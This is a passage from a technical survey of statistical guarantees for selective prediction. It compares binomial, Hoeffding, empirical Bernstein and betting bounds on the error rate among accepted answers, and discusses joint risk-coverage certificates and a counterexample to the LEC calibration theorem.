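But boxes from the same image share its blur, lighting and clutter. In an extreme case, the detector accepts eight boxes in every image, and they are either all right or all wrong. If 5% of images go wrong, the true error rate is 5%, and the effective number of trials is 1,000. The binomial calculation on 8,000 boxes would still certify a rate below 5% whenever 45 or fewer of the 1,000 images went wrong. That happens about 26% of the time, when it should happen at most 5% of the time.

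For the two-bound certificate, only the images have to be independent. Dividing each image's counts by 20 gives two numbers between 0 and 1, with averages of 0.4 for accepted boxes and 0.012 for wrong ones. These averages match the running example, so two Hoeffding bounds again give 15.4%. This time the certificate is valid however the errors cluster within an image. Clopper-Pearson does not apply to these fractions, but an empirical Bernstein or betting bound on each average would usually be tighter than Hoeffding when most images contain few errors.

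Conditioning on acceptance is still possible here, though awkward. The developer can number the 20 places in each image's list and draw one at random. If the place is empty, the image counts as an abstention. If it holds an accepted box, the developer checks that box. Each image now gives at most one decision. An image with $N$ accepted boxes, $W$ of them wrong, yields an acceptance with probability $N/20$ and an error with probability $W/20$, so the ratio of expected errors to expected acceptances is unchanged. On average, 1,000 images would yield 400 acceptances and 12 errors. With those counts, the exact bound is 4.8% after checking only 400 boxes. The drawback is that the result depends on the random draw and discards most of the boxes.

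Drawing one accepted box from each image would be a mistake, because it changes the quantity being measured. If one image has a single accepted box, which is correct, and another has nine, all wrong, then 90% of accepted boxes are wrong, but a box drawn from a randomly chosen image is wrong only half the time.

### Weights, separate samples and published figures

Acceptance can be a weight instead of a yes-or-no decision. A system might answer a random half of its borderline cases, or an insurer might weight each accepted claim by the money at stake. The target becomes a ratio of weighted averages, and the two-bound proof still applies unchanged if the weights have a known maximum. A random draw can again turn a weight between 0 and 1 into a yes-or-no acceptance, with the same loss of information.

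Weights also arise from how people choose which examples to label. SUPG, the method in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (2020), selects records from a large database with a model that takes little compute and checks a limited sample with one that takes much more. Users can set a target for precision, which is the share of selected records that match their query and equals one minus selective risk. For uniform samples, SUPG handles precision by conditioning on the sampled records above the cut-off.

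A bound on recall, the share of all matching records that the selection includes, combines separate bounds on the matching records above and below the cut-off, each using half of $\delta$. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) describes the general method as putting a lower bound on those above and an upper bound on those below.

Under uniform sampling, conditioning would also work for recall, since each matching record in the sample is either above the cut-off or below it. SUPG gains efficiency by sampling high-scoring records more often and reweighting them to compensate. A sum of unequal weights is not a binomial count, but the two-bound formula still works on weighted averages. SUPG's guarantee is approximate because it uses a normal approximation that becomes accurate as the sample grows. *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* reports that the approximation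 was adequate above 100 labelled records, and that thresholds chosen without confidence bounds missed their targets in up to 80% of runs.

Developers often estimate coverage on a separate sample because this needs no labels. Suppose the developer adds 100,000 unlabelled inputs, and the system accepts 40,000 of them. If the error bound is allowed a 4.5% failure probability and the coverage bound 0.5%, the lower bound on coverage rises from 36.0% to 39.6%, and the quotient falls from 5.44% to 4.95%. That is low enough to certify the target, but still higher than the 4.8% that conditioning gave without the extra inputs. Even knowing coverage exactly would only lower the quotient to 4.84%. Unlabelled inputs are most useful when the accepted answers can't be treated as a simple count.

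Readers without the raw data may have to use this method. If a report gives an upper bound on the joint error rate and a lower bound on coverage, they can divide the first by the second to get an upper bound on the error rate among accepted predictions. The probability that this bound fails is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities. Readers don't need to know whether the same examples were used for both bounds, but both must refer to the same system, threshold and population of inputs.

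### The joint error rate or the ratio?

The two bounds are useful even to someone who never divides them. In the running example, with a 2.5% failure probability for each bound, a manager who expects 10,000 similar inputs a day can plan for an average of at most 209 wrong answers and at least 3,695 inputs handled automatically. If an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of 0.1, the expected loss per input is at most 0.084. All these statements hold together with 95% confidence. The pair that Cieślak and Czyżewski use, on coverage and the conditional error rate, is better for a user who wants only the ratio and a coverage floor, while the pair used here also limits the total number of errors.

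Some recent work goes further and makes the joint error rate the main quantity. Traub and colleagues call it generalized risk, and part of their argument for it is about how much a single error counts when a measure averages over all thresholds. With 1,000 inputs, an error on the most confident prediction adds about 11 times as much to the area under the selective-risk curve as an error in the middle of the ranking, but only twice as much to the area under the joint-error curve. Switching measures substantially changed the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of six data sets. Kuboyama uses the same measure to choose between trained models.

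The joint error rate is also easier to certify because it has no random denominator and never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, uses both properties to study a personal assistant that reuses a stored response when a classifier labels the request with high confidence. The "risk" is the probability that a request is both misclassified and served a stored response. On MASSIVE, a benchmark of such requests, Basu reports 94.0% coverage at a target risk of 10%.

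The objection to the joint error rate is that it counts every abstention as a success, whereas a person who receives an answer wants to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. A system that answers 5% of its inputs and gets all of them wrong meets a 5% target for the joint rate. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses both measures and converts a limit on selective risk into one on the joint rate by multiplying it by coverage, so the permitted joint rate shrinks as the system answers less. With a fixed joint target, the permitted selective risk instead rises as coverage falls. The effect is small at 94% coverage, where a joint error rate of 10% corresponds to a selective risk of 10.6%. On a smaller benchmark, Basu reports 18.5% coverage at the same 10% target, which alone would allow 54% of the stored responses served to be wrong.

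## Third view: turn the ratio into one linear inequality

A developer can restate an error target for accepted answers as a limit on the joint error rate, which removes the division. If coverage is positive, multiplying both sides of $R\le\alpha$ by $E[A]$ gives

$$\frac{E[AL]}{E[A]}\le\alpha \iff E[AL]\le\alpha\,E[A] \iff E[A(L-\alpha)]\le 0.$$

*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) derives this equivalence and uses it to build a guarantee that holds on average over calibration samples. The equivalence also works for a high-probability certificate. The developer computes $Z=A(L-\alpha)$ for every input, then an upper confidence bound on the average of $Z$. If the bound is at or below zero, selective risk meets the target, except with probability $\delta$.

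With a 5% target, $Z$ is 0 for an abstention, −0.05 for a right answer and 0.95 for a wrong one. In the running example, the target allows 20 errors among the 400 accepted answers, and the system made 12. The values of $Z$ therefore add up to −8, and their average over 1,000 inputs is −0.008. To certify the error rate, we still need to check whether −0.008 is far enough below zero.

Bounding one average requires no union bound, so the bound can use all of $\delta$. Unlike two separate bounds, it also accounts for the dependence between errors and acceptances. Fieller's method uses the same variable but treats its average as normally distributed, an approximation the bounds below don't need.

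The inequality also covers systems made of several models. *LEC* describes a two-model system in which the first model passes on inputs it is too uncertain about, and the system abstains if the second model is also too uncertain. Let $A$ be 1 when either model answers. Each input still gets at most one answer, so the condition on $Z$ is unchanged.

### Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds

Whatever the target, the largest possible $Z$ exceeds the smallest by exactly 1. The Hoeffding margin for 1,000 inputs at $\delta=0.05$ is therefore 0.0387, and the certificate requires

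$$0.012-0.4\,\alpha+0.0387\le 0.$$

The smallest target that passes is 12.7%, which is lower than the 15.4% from two separate Hoeffding bounds but well above the 9.1% from a Hoeffding bound on the 400 accepted answers. Coverage still matters, even though the inequality does not divide by it, because the observed risk must be below the target by at least the margin divided by the coverage, here $0.0387/0.4$, or 9.7 percentage points. At the same observed rates, the developer would need about 23,400 inputs to certify a 5% target.

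Most of the slack comes from the rejected inputs, whose $Z$ is exactly zero. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give a bound that takes advantage of this. For $n$ independent values with a range of 1 and sample variance $V$, the true average exceeds the observed one by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

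except with probability $\delta$. The first term shrinks when the values vary little. The second term doesn't depend on the variance and fades quickly as the sample grows. The logarithm contains $2/\delta$ instead of $1/\delta$ because the proof must also allow for a sample variance that is too low.

At a target of 7.5%, the sample variance of $Z$ is 0.012, compared with a maximum of 0.25 for a variable with this range. The bound's two terms, 0.0095 and 0.0086, add up to 0.0181. The average of $Z$ is −0.0181, so 7.5% is the smallest target this bound can certify. Certifying 5% at the same observed rates would take about 3,140 inputs, less than a seventh of the number required by Hoeffding's bound.

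The same bound on the 400 accepted answers alone also gives 7.5%. An identity that Yu and Liu use explains the match. Write $\hat c$ for observed coverage, $\hat R$ for observed selective risk and $\hat\sigma^2$ for the variance of the losses among accepted answers. Then, up to small-sample corrections,

$$V\approx\hat c\,\big[\hat\sigma^2+(1-\hat c)(\hat R-\alpha)^2\big].$$

Conditioning on acceptance would leave only $\hat\sigma^2$ in the brackets. The extra term comes from including the rejected inputs, and it is small when the observed risk is close to the target. Here it is 0.001, compared with 0.029 for $\hat\sigma^2$.

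Dividing two separate bounds gives a looser bound on the ratio. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) divides an empirical Bernstein bound on the numerator by a Clopper-Pearson bound on the denominator. It uses empirical Bernstein for the numerator because its losses are weighted to correct for incomplete follow-up and so are not counts. The same pairing gives a bound of 8.8% in the running example.

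None of these figures is as low as the 4.8% from the exact binomial bound. For binary losses and a fixed threshold, the linear inequality has no advantage over counting errors among accepted answers. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends the exact binomial result whenever the loss is binary. The inequality is more useful for graded losses, where there are no errors to count.

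### Betting against the target

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, bound an average by imagining a gambler who bets against a proposed value. To certify a target $\alpha$, the gambler bets that selective risk is below it. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each input, chooses a stake $\lambda$ between 0 and $1/(1-\alpha)$. The outcome then multiplies the wealth by $1-\lambda Z$:

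- An abstention leaves the wealth unchanged.
- A right answer multiplies it by $1+\lambda\alpha$.
- A wrong answer multiplies it by $1-\lambda(1-\alpha)$.

If selective risk is at or above $\alpha$, the average of $Z$ is at least zero, and no way of choosing stakes can make the wealth grow on average, provided each stake depends only on earlier inputs. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$. So if the wealth reaches 20, the developer can certify the target at $\delta=0.05$.

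Suppose the developer guesses from other data that the error rate is $p$, and stakes $(\alpha-p)/(\alpha(1-\alpha))$ every time. A right answer then multiplies the wealth by $(1-p)/(1-\alpha)$ and a wrong one by $p/\alpha$. Each factor is the outcome's probability under the guess divided by its probability under the target, so the final wealth is a likelihood ratio. With a guess of 3% and a target of 5%, 388 right answers and 12 wrong ones turn a wealth of 1 into about 7, short of the required 20. The wealth reaches 20 at a target of 5.6%. With a poorer guess, the target must be higher to reach 20. It rises to 6.0% for a guess of 2% and 7.8% for a guess of 1%.

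Abstentions don't change the wealth, so betting on all 1,000 values of $Z$ gives the same result as betting on the 400 accepted answers, provided the stakes depend only on accepted answers. Conditioning on acceptance and using the linear inequality are then the same test. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, applies it to accepted outputs of six open-weight language models on structured tasks such as extracting names from text. The order of the inputs can affect the final wealth when stakes adapt, so Kotte bets in 22 orders fixed in advance and requires all of them to succeed. Across 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target, Hoeffding certified 51 at strict targets, empirical Bernstein 72 and betting 80. At looser targets, Hoeffding sometimes beat empirical Bernstein.

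In practice, the stakes are calculated from running estimates of the mean and variance. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) adapts the usual formula to variables with any known limits, which $Z$ needs because it can be negative. In the simulations of *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, this kind of bound was the tightest for every graded loss. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of betting, which helps explain why better stakes improve on them. Newer methods, such as *STaR-Bets* (2025), choose stakes to suit a sample size known in advance, as it usually is in calibration. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) aims for intervals that become as narrow as the normal approximation in large samples while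 remaining valid in small ones.

### Why coverage still needs its own bound

A system that never answers has $Z=0$ for every input and satisfies $E[Z]\le 0$, although its selective risk is undefined. The inequality implies $R\le\alpha$ only if coverage is positive, so a proof has to establish positive coverage separately. One accepted input in the sample is enough, because a system with zero coverage would never accept any. The inequality also allows a system that hardly ever answers. To exclude such a system, the user sets a coverage floor, and the developer checks that a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on coverage is at or above the floor.

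Some floors are impossible at any sample size. Let $\mu$ be the average loss if the system answered everything, and suppose it exceeds the target. Accepted inputs may contribute at most $\alpha$ each on average, and rejected ones can account for at most 1 each. With coverage $c$, this means $\mu\le\alpha c+(1-c)$, or

$$c\le\frac{1-\mu}{1-\alpha}.$$

Kotte recommends checking this before choosing any bound. On a name-extraction benchmark where the largest model had an average loss of 24%, a 10% target caps coverage at 84.4%. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions that five of the models got wrong 80% of the time on average, the cap is 21.8%. A system reaches the cap only if every rejected answer has the maximum loss of 1 and the accepted answers have an average loss of exactly $\alpha$, so real coverage will usually be lower.

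Few guarantees yet combine a risk limit with a coverage floor. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, published in October 2026, found that the work it reviewed maximised or reported coverage but did not guarantee it together with selective risk. It presented the joint requirement as its own construction, but Yu and Liu had published a certificate for the same combination in June.

### Yu and Liu's joint certificate

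Yu and Liu want to guarantee, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that selective risk is at most $\alpha$, coverage is at least $\pi$, and utility is above a reported figure, all simultaneously. They define utility as $E[Av-c(1-A)]$, where $v$ is the value of an accepted answer and $c$ is now the penalty for abstaining. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0 and the penalty for abstaining is 0.1, the running example has an observed utility of 0.328. An empirical Bernstein lower bound with $\delta=0.05$ puts the true utility above 0.27.

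The method divides the labelled data into three parts. The developer uses the first to train the predictor and the confidence score, and the second to fix a grid of $m$ candidate settings, along with the target, the floor and $\delta$. Each setting pairs an acceptance threshold with a second threshold that controls the output, such as how many labels a set-valued answer contains. The developer uses the third part once, to compute the certificate. In a stress test where Yu and Liu let certification data leak into the earlier steps, the certificate was false in 24.8% of 1,000 trials, above the 10% that $\delta$ allowed.

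For every setting in the grid, the procedure computes three bounds on the third part of the data:

1. an empirical Bernstein upper bound on the average of $A(L-\alpha)$;
2. a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on coverage;
3. an empirical Bernstein lower bound on utility.

The procedure keeps the settings whose first bound is at or below zero and whose second bound is at or above the floor, then returns the one with the highest lower bound on utility. If no settings remain, it returns "infeasible". The target may still be achievable, since the procedure might certify a setting with a larger sample.

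Every bound's failure probability includes a factor of $1/m$, so all the bounds hold together across the grid, and the developer may pick any surviving setting. On a small sample, this protection substantially raises the smallest target the developer could certify. In the running example, with Yu and Liu's constants, that target rises from 7.5% to 10.6% for a single setting, and to 13.6% if that setting is one of 35.

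Much of the looseness in the bounds for a single setting comes from guarantees that some users won't need. The proof gives half of $\delta$ to the guarantee on utility and an eighth to showing that good settings pass. The guarantees on risk and coverage together use only $\delta/8$. With $\delta=0.05$, the chance that either is false is at most 0.625%, so it is unsurprising that the method made no false claims in 237 certificates on simulated data. A developer who wants only a risk limit and a coverage floor could divide $\delta$ between those two and get tighter bounds.

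### The sample-size condition

The theorem assumes that the certification sample satisfies

$$n\ge\frac{32\ln(32m/\delta)}{\pi}.$$

For 35 settings, a floor of 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is 10.02 and the condition requires 3,206 labelled examples. At the floor, the system would accept about 320 of them. Doubling the number of settings adds only about 220 examples, while a floor of 0.01 raises the requirement to about 32,000.

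For any setting whose coverage reaches the floor, the condition ensures that the Clopper-Pearson bound is, with high probability, at least half the true coverage, so a setting with twice the required coverage passes the coverage check. The part of the proof that shows certificates are valid doesn't use the condition. At any sample size of two or more, an empirical Bernstein bound at or below zero implies $E[A(L-\alpha)]\le 0$, and passing the Clopper-Pearson coverage check implies enough coverage. Too small a sample makes an "infeasible" result more likely, but it doesn't raise the rate of false certificates above the promised limit.

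Nor does meeting the condition ensure that the procedure will find a good setting. For losses between 0 and 1, Yu and Liu prove that a setting passes, with high probability, if its coverage is at least $2\pi$ and its selective risk is below the target by at least

$$\gamma=4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(64m/\delta)}{n\pi}}+\frac{14\ln(64m/\delta)}{3\pi(n-1)}.$$

At the minimum sample size, $\gamma$ always exceeds 0.7, so no setting can qualify at any ordinary target. With 35 settings and a floor of 0.1, bringing $\gamma$ below 0.05 would take about 705,000 examples. The strongest utility guarantee compares the chosen setting with the best one that has this margin, so it is empty whenever $\gamma$ exceeds the target. Yu and Liu acknowledge that this happened in their main experiments. Two weaker guarantees remain, the lower bound on the chosen setting's utility and a limit on how far that utility can be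 below the best among the certified settings.

### From one over the floor to one over its square root

The leading term of $\gamma$ has the floor under a square root, which Yu and Liu present as their main statistical gain. By contrast, a Hoeffding margin divided by coverage grows tenfold when the floor drops from 10% to 1%.

The empirical Bernstein margin is smaller when coverage is low. Since $Z$ is zero for every abstention and between −1 and 1 otherwise, its variance is at most the coverage $c$. The leading term of the margin is then at most proportional to $\sqrt{c/n}$, and dividing by $c$ leaves $1/\sqrt{cn}$. Lowering the coverage floor from 10% to 1% multiplies this term by about 3.2. The second term still grows tenfold, but it starts much smaller in a large sample.

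Yu and Liu also prove that the Hoeffding version can't do better than a factor of one over the floor. They consider a certificate that divides a fixed Hoeffding margin by a valid lower bound on coverage, and they choose a distribution whose true coverage equals the floor. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the lower bound is then at or below the floor, so the quotient is at least the margin divided by the floor.

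This applies only to certificates of that form. A Hoeffding bound on the accepted answers alone already has coverage under the square root without using the variance, so conditioning on acceptance achieves the same improvement. Yu and Liu leave open how well the best possible certificate could do.

### ImageNet, COCO and ADE20K

Yu and Liu's comparisons depend heavily on the baseline. On ImageNet, they used three residual networks, 33,000 certification images, 35 settings, a 5% target and a 1% coverage floor.

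| Network | Joint certificate: highest certified coverage | Hoeffding margin divided by the floor | Hoeffding margin divided by a Clopper-Pearson bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27.5% | 0% | 27.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.5% | 0% | 80.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 82.9% | 0% | 82.9% |

The baseline that divides by the floor has a margin of 1.05, which is more than the largest possible loss, so it could not have certified anything on any data. The joint certificate reaches the same maximum coverage as the baseline that divides by a Clopper-Pearson bound on coverage, but it can certify more settings, with 21 against 7 on ResNet-50 and 33 against 27 on each of the other two networks.

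The 1% floor did not affect these results. Even if every accepted answer were right, the empirical Bernstein bound in the risk check would fall to zero only after about 610 acceptances, or 1.9% of the images. At that point the Clopper-Pearson bound on coverage is already above 1%.

On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, a segmentation model labels every pixel, and the loss is the share of pixels it gets wrong. Yu and Liu used 4,000 certification images and 15 settings, and set the target, the floor and $\delta$ to 10% each. Over 30 random splits, the joint certificate reached a median coverage of 22.1% and returned "infeasible" once. The Hoeffding baselines, including one on accepted images alone, certified nothing on any split, which explains the reported gain of 22 percentage points. The certified utility was at least 0.199 and within 0.062 of the best among the certified settings.

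That gain comes from a modest difference in margins. With about 880 accepted images and the low variance that Yu and Liu report, the empirical Bernstein margin is 3.6 points and the Hoeffding margin on accepted images is 5.3 points. With a 10% target, some settings passed with the smaller margin but not with the larger one.

On ADE20K, another segmentation benchmark, the result was reversed, and the Hoeffding baseline did better by 4.3 points with one model and 10.7 with another. Yu and Liu had only 1,500 certification images and used a binary loss, which counts an image as an error if the predicted regions overlap the true ones too little. The losses varied more, and the second term of the empirical Bernstein bound was large at this sample size. Yu and Liu treat these runs as outside their theorem, because its condition required 2,712 images. The risk and coverage guarantees don't depend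 on that condition, so they still hold.

When the loss is binary, we can also count the errors and use an exact binomial bound. At one ADE20K setting with 750 accepted images, the reported variance implies that about 72 predictions were wrong. With the failure probability shared across 15 settings, the upper bound on the selective risk is about 15% using Hoeffding's inequality, about 17% using the joint certificate's margin, and just under 13% using a Clopper-Pearson bound on the accepted images.

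Yu and Liu derive a rule, based on the variance of the accepted losses and the number of acceptances, for when their margin is smaller than Hoeffding's. The rule was correct in all 3,750 cases they checked. This mostly confirms the algebra, since the rule is a rearrangement of the two formulas.

Yu and Liu also compared their joint certificate with bounds that cover only selective risk. On ImageNet, its margin was consistently wider than that of an empirical Bernstein bound on accepted images, by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6. A betting bound was narrower than the joint certificate at most settings on the two larger networks, but the joint certificate was narrower on ResNet-50 at low coverage. They attribute the extra width to what their certificate covers besides risk: a coverage floor, a utility bound and a free choice among the settings.

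## Fourth view: guarantee the error rate only on average

A high-probability certificate needs a margin in case the calibration sample is unlucky, so the exact binomial test allows only 12 errors in the running example rather than 20. A developer can instead require only that the target hold on average over the calibration samples they might have drawn and the inputs that might arrive. Samples that give a strict threshold can then offset those that give a loose one, so the rule needs less margin and the system can answer more inputs.

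The best-known rule of this kind allows one error fewer than the target rate would permit, however many answers the system accepts. With 4,000 accepted answers and a 5% target, it allows 199 errors, while the exact binomial test allows about 177.

Whether the weaker guarantee is enough depends on how many times the developer calibrates. A company that recalibrates every week, or runs hundreds of separately calibrated systems, may care mainly about the total number of errors. A hospital that calibrates one system and uses it for three years relies on a single calibration, and if that calibration leads to an error rate above the target, the rate stays too high for all three years.

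### Three error rates that can disagree

Suppose half of all calibration samples lead to a strict threshold, with 20% coverage and a selective risk of 1%. The other half lead to a loose one, with 60% coverage and a selective risk of 6%. The target is 5%. Three different error rates describe this procedure:

- The selective risk of the threshold actually chosen is either 1% or 6%. A high-probability guarantee limits this rate, and here half of all developers would miss the target.
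- The ratio of expectations averages errors and acceptances over calibration samples before dividing. The average joint error rate is 1.9% and the average coverage is 40%, so the ratio is 4.75% and meets the target.
- The false discovery rate is the expected share of wrong answers among those accepted in a batch of test inputs, with a batch that has no acceptances counting as zero. In large batches it is 3.5%. In batches of five it is 3.3%, because the strict threshold accepts nothing in about a third of them.

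The ratio of expectations weights each calibration sample in proportion to its coverage, so the loose threshold counts three times as much as the strict one. The false discovery rate weights batches equally. Either can be larger. If the strict threshold had the 6% risk and the loose one the 1% risk, the ratio would be 2.25%, below the false discovery rate, which would still be 3.5% in large batches. In a batch of one, the false discovery rate equals the joint error rate.

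*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between its target, the ratio of expectations, and the false discovery rate. Jin and Candès's conformal selection method controls the false discovery rate for a batch. It gives each test input a p-value by comparing it with the calibration examples, then uses a multiple-testing procedure to decide which inputs to accept. Conformal alignment applies the idea to the outputs of large pretrained models. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends the idea to graded losses with e-values, non-negative statistics whose average is at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested.

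### The count rule

Wang and colleagues presented Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC) at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The method starts from the linear form of the error target and applies it directly to the calibration counts. With $K$ errors among $M$ accepted answers, a threshold passes if

$$K-\alpha M\le -1,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{K+1}{M}\le\alpha .$$

The extra 1 allows for the most that one unseen input could add. LEC tries every confidence score in the calibration sample as a threshold and keeps the most permissive one that passes. If none passes, the system abstains on every input. The published theorem states that this procedure keeps the ratio of expectations at or below $\alpha$ when the data are exchangeable.

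In the running example, $(12+1)/400=0.0325$, so the given threshold passes at any target of 3.25% or higher. This figure isn't comparable to the 4.8% from the exact binomial bound, which has a 5% failure probability, because it is just the observed error rate plus a quarter of a percentage point. If the true selective risk were 5%, the count rule would pass a 5% target whenever the 400 accepted answers contained at most 19 errors. This would happen about 47% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the binomial test.

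The smaller margin retains more answers. Wang and colleagues compared LEC with Clopper-Pearson and Hoeffding bounds on two question-answering benchmarks, CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) and TriviaQA (open-ended). They reported the share of a model's correct answers that each method accepts, averaged over 500 random splits.

| Benchmark and model | Target error rate | Clopper-Pearson | LEC |
|---|---|---|---|
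| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 39.1% | 48.9% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 5% | 62.4% | 71.9% |
| TriviaQA, LLaMA-3.1-70B | 5% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| CommonsenseQA, Vicuna-13B | 10% | 13.7% | 27.9% |
| CommonsenseQA, LLaMA-3.1-70B | 5% | 63.3% | 65.7% |

The gain is largest where the confidence score leaves few acceptable answers, and it disappears where the model is accurate enough to answer nearly everything. LEC uses up almost all of the permitted error. On CommonsenseQA with the OpenChat-3.5 model and a 5% target, the error rate among accepted answers averaged 4.97%. With an average that close to the limit, many of the individual splits were probably above it. (The paper's plots label this observed rate "FDR", although its theorem concerns the ratio of expectations.)

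For two-model routing, LEC searches over pairs of thresholds. For each pair, it adds up errors and acceptances across the whole system and applies the same count rule. It then picks the passing pair that accepts the most inputs. The thresholds have to be set jointly, because when Wang and colleagues calibrated each model separately at the same target, the combined system's error rate exceeded that target. A likely reason is that the second model receives only inputs that were hard for the first, but was calibrated on easy ones too.

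On CommonsenseQA with a 5% target, Qwen2.5-3B alone accepted 20.3% of questions. Routing the rest to LLaMA-3.1-8B raised that to 33.9%, only slightly more than the 33.4% that LLaMA-3.1-8B accepted alone. Routing mainly saved computation here, since the smaller model handled about half of the accepted questions.

### A counterexample with 25 calibration examples

In November 2026, Wang, Ye and colleagues, a team that includes three of LEC's authors, showed that the theorem is false. In their counterexample, the inputs' uncertainty scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The system accepts every input whose score is at or below a cut-off, and whether an answer is right depends only on which of four bands the score falls in.

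| Uncertainty score | Answers in this band | Selective risk with the cut-off at the end of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | all right | 0% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | all wrong | 50% |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | all right | 16.7% |
| 0.6 to 1 | all wrong | 50% |

The target error rate is 20%. Cut-offs up to 0.125 and from 0.5 to 0.625 meet it, and all others fail. LEC uses 25 independent examples from this population and sets the cut-off at the highest score where the number of errors minus 0.2 times the number of acceptances is at most −1.

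What the rule does depends on how the 25 examples fall into the bands. On average, 2.5 land in each of the narrow bands and 10 in each of the wide ones. Four samples close to that average lead to very different cut-offs:

| Examples in the four bands | Accepted, with errors | Average position of the cut-off | True selective risk there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 10, 10 | none passes | abstains | undefined |
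| 3, 2, 10, 10 | 15, with 2 errors | 0.564 | 17.7% |
| 3, 1, 11, 10 | 16, with 2 errors | 0.636 | 21.4% |
| 3, 0, 12, 10 | 17, with 2 errors | 0.673 | 25.7% |

In the last row, the sample has no examples from the narrow band of wrong answers. The first 15 accepted answers are all correct, which brings the count to −3. Two errors from the top band would still pass, at −1.4, but a third would raise the count to −0.6 and fail. Because the sample contains too few errors, the rule moves the cut-off too far. Samples with too many errors don't offset this, because they make the system abstain, and an abstaining system adds neither errors nor acceptances.

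There are 3,276 ways to divide 25 examples among four bands. Wang, Ye and colleagues used exact fractions to compute the probability of each and the expected result of the rule. The rule finds a passing threshold in 46.0% of samples. Averaged over all samples, coverage is 25.97% and the joint error rate is 5.40%, so the ratio of expectations is 20.80%. This is only slightly above the target, but the excess can't be simulation error because the calculation is exact.

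The excess can be far larger. Suppose the uncertainty score carries no information and every answer has a 40% chance of being wrong. With a 20% target, LEC accepts something whenever the five most confident calibration answers are all right, because five right answers bring the count to −1. That alone has a probability of $0.6^5$, or 7.8%. Whatever threshold LEC then picks, 40% of the accepted answers will be wrong on average, because neither the score nor the calibration sample helps predict whether the next answer is right. The ratio of expectations is therefore 40%, twice the target. Wang, Ye and colleagues use the same kind of score to show that abstaining after a failed check does not restore an average guarantee.

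### Why the proof needs a monotone loss

Write $Z_i(t)$ for $A(L-\alpha)$ on example $i$ at threshold $t$, and let $\hat t$ be the threshold that LEC chooses from $n$ calibration examples. Example $n+1$ is the new input. The published proof relies on the equation

$$E\big[Z_{n+1}(\hat t)\big]=\frac{1}{n+1}\,E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}Z_i(\hat t)\Big].$$

This equation is false because it treats the new input as interchangeable with the calibration examples. LEC chose $\hat t$ because the calibration values add up to −1 or less at that threshold, without using the new input. In the four-band population, the left side is +0.0021 and the right side is at most −0.0176. If the equation were true, the calibration examples would contribute at most −1 to the sum and the new one at most 1, so the average would be at most zero. The proof also uses −1 for samples in which nothing passes, where the sum is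 zero.

LEC borrows the argument from conformal risk control, which deals with this in an extra step. That step compares $\hat t$ with a reference threshold $t^*$ chosen from all $n+1$ examples, including the new one. Because $t^*$ depends on all $n+1$ examples in the same way, the equation is true for $t^*$. The threshold $\hat t$ is chosen from $n$ examples and allows for the worst possible new one, so it is always at least as strict as $t^*$. If a stricter threshold can never increase the loss, the new input's loss at $\hat t$ is at most its loss at $t^*$, and the guarantee follows.

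The selective loss doesn't have that property. A stricter threshold lowers $Z$ from $1-\alpha$ to 0 when it excludes a wrong answer, but raises $Z$ from $-\alpha$ to 0 when it excludes a right one. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* pointed out in August 2026 that the finite-sample theorem therefore can't be applied directly to this loss. The paper instead smooths the observed risk curve into a monotone one, and guarantees control only as the calibration sample grows without limit.

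### Selective Conformal Risk Control keeps the loss monotone

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026; first released December 2025) avoids the problem by giving each accepted input a set of candidate labels instead of one answer. One threshold decides which inputs to accept, and another decides how large the sets are. Enlarging a set never raises the loss, so for a fixed group of accepted inputs the loss is monotone in the set-size threshold.

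Choosing the acceptance threshold could still spoil exchangeability. In the version called SCRC-T, the developer chooses it to reach a coverage target, using the confidence scores of the calibration inputs and the new input together. This requires no labels and treats all $n+1$ inputs alike, so the accepted ones remain exchangeable. The developer then sets the size threshold by applying ordinary conformal risk control to the accepted calibration examples. The resulting guarantee holds on average and needs only exchangeability, and coverage is also guaranteed on average. However, the developer must repeat the calculation for every new input.

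The printed counting rule allows $\lceil(m+1)\alpha\rceil-1$ errors among $m$ accepted calibration examples, but it must round $(m+1)\alpha$ down for the argument to hold. With 14 accepted examples and a 10% target, rounding up permits one error, and the true rate can then be 2/15, or 13.3%. The excess is always below $1/(m+1)$, which is negligible when $m$ is large.

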